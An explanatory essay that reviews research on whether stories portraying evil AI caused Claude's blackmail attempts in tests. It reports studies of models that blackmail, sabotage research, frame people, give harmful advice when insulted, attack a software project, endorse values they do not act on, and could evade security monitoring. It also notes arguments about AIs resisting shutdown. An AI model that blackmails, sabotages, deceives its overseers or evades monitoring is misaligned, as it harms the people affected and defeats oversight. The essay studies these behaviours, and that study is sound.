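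In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found no sign that any part of Anthropic's post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that gaps in safety training were "largely responsible". Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, and Claude had hardly practised behaving well when working on its own with tools such as email. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as its pretraining text suggests an AI would.

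Another test gave some support to this idea. Given a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good conduct partly to the character called Claude. But the model still misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

The researchers then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories in which AIs follow Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Misconduct fell significantly, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a larger experiment, training on both documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the researchers' stories described a character's reasoning as well as its actions, and showed it setting boundaries or staying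 calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

Training without stories also worked, sometimes better:

| Extra training | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution documents and stories | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | Average of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime | 22% | 15% |
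| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning | The same average | 22% | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | The same average | 22% | About 1% |

In the advice conversations, the human has the dilemma and Claude helps them think it through. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. The 65% and the 22% in the table come from different experiments, so they don't prove that advice works better than stories. The results do show that developers can nearly eliminate this behaviour in tests without changing what the model has read about AI. The reasons Claude gives also seem to matter more than the situation described. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, misconduct stayed at 19%.

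Even if good stories reduce blackmail, bad stories may not have caused it, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, but they didn't test this by removing science fiction from a model's training text. Human blackmailers are common in crime novels and news reports, and the model may have learned from them what to do with a compromising email.

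### What the headlines left out

Anthropic's announcement on X was already simpler than the research. The company named the original source of the behaviour as "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* (Vermes, 2026) also quoted the next sentence, in which the company admitted that its post-training at the time hadn't made the behaviour any better. "Internet text" could mean a newspaper article or a safety researcher's blog.

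In the Euronews article *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, Leistner reduced this to "fictional stories" and didn't mention the gaps in safety training. Readers could easily have concluded that Anthropic had traced the behaviour to particular novels or films. Vermes described the source more accurately, as journalism, speculation, fiction and social media posts, but asked why the company was blaming all of humanity for a fault in its own product. That criticism applies less to the paper than to the announcement, because the paper puts most of the responsibility on Anthropic's training.

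### Stories with no AI in them

The closest test of stories themselves, *Story Imprinting* (September 2026), used stories whose characters were all human. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for help. In 100 of them, the person asking turns rude, and the helper responds with friendly but subtly harmful advice. In later ordinary conversations about subjects such as medicine and home safety, the model gave harmful advice 16% of the time when the user insulted it, compared with about 1% for a model trained only on harmless stories. It never did so when the user stayed polite. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, it gave sensible advice until the user was rude, then recommended bypassing the breaker.

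Another model, Kimi-K2.6, picked up preferences that no character had stated. In one set of stories, a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets but shows reluctance through body language, such as fingers pausing over the keyboard. After training on these stories, the model became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

Some characters influenced the model more than others. The researchers wrote stories in which helpful people start talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive people talk about crows. In the same situation, the model was more likely to talk about bees. Characters who resembled a helpful assistant generally had more influence on it, and people at Yale or Cambridge had more influence than otherwise identical people at less famous universities.

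This complicates the worry about science fiction. Skynet may have little influence on an assistant because it is so unlike one, but HAL's politeness, competence and eagerness to help could make it a worse example. The behaviour of butlers, doctors and secretaries in novels without any robots may matter as well. However, the training stories were brief scenes with hardly any plot, and the model trained on thousands of them at once, after it had already become an assistant. That is much more concentrated exposure than one copy of *2001* among billions of web pages.

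### How easily later training undoes the effect

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how strongly training documents determine a model's motives. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following an egalitarian charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the approaches later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

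The researchers repeated the experiment but changed 164 of the practice assignments, or 2%, so that the right answer was the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, but when they asked it about its values, it endorsed the charter about as often as before. Reassuring answers in conversation are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to act on the values in what it read.

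If 164 examples can outweigh a library of documents about fair-minded AIs, good post-training may also outweigh a library of documents about sinister ones. But post-training can also reward behavior that no developer intended, and hopeful stories in the training text may then offer little protection. Claude Mythos 5, which attacked a stranger's software project during a test in July 2026, came after Anthropic had adopted the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*.

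Other work suggests that values last longer if they are introduced early in a model's training. Minder and colleagues added short first-person reflections on right and wrong to about 10% of the documents in a model's pretraining. Models trained on these reflections from the beginning made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Models trained on them only at the end hardly improved on the dilemmas, though they became harder to trick into helping with dangerous requests. But Tice's team had found that late additions gave most of the benefit. The two groups used different material and different tests, and neither has explained the disagreement.

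### Should writers or developers change what they do?

*Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) compares AI companies to parents who tell their toddlers about every bad decision in human history and only occasionally about something that went right. If the comparison is fair, someone should provide better stories. Developers could do this instead of novelists, because developers choose the training text. Tice's team made a large difference with documents that added only 1% to that text. A novelist who stops writing about dangerous machines changes almost nothing, because the existing stories will remain.

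Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, worried that people would use the hypothesis to blame those who warn about AI for the danger itself. Turner agreed and added a note headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations", where he wrote that self-censorship would make too little difference to matter, because models train on trillions of tokens. Another commenter argued that if training on unfiltered text can produce dangerous AI, people need to know that, and they can't find out without discussing dangerous AI.

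Developers have several options, which Transformer describes:

- **Filtering.** They can remove text that portrays AI as treacherous. This helped in Tice's study, but less than adding good examples did. Once the good examples were there, filtering as well brought misaligned choices after post-training down only from 9% to 7%.
- **Labelling.** They can keep such stories but mark them as bad examples, so that the model learns to recognise similar ones that nobody has marked.
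- **Adding good examples.** The authors of *AI 2027* have suggested giving an AI a million stories about AIs that cooperate with people. One organisation received $5,000 to explore an AI fiction publishing house for this purpose.

Examples of good AI behavior may need to include chances to behave badly. In many of the documents that worked for Tice's team, an AI considers deceiving people or taking power and decides against it, whereas Huck's amiable companion rarely faces such a choice. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that documents explaining how a model should behave can change what it learns from later examples, so that two models with identical later training end up with different values. Developers can also leave the training documents unchanged and reward good conduct in realistic situations, which Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report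 led to broad improvements in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*.

A science-fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article thought the whole approach was mistaken. The writer argued that, because of instrumental convergence, a sufficiently intelligent machine would resist being switched off whether or not it had read about machines that do. Better stories about AI don't answer that argument. But a model that knows how deception works won't necessarily be inclined to deceive. Turner's hypothesis is about that inclination, and it may matter most for models like today's, which still get much of their character from human writing.

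The case for keeping some text away from models is stronger for technical writing than for fiction. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, wants developers to filter out detailed discussions of security measures. A model trying to evade those measures would then have to work out how by itself, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. A paper explaining how a company monitors its AI agents could help such a model far more than *The Terminator* would.
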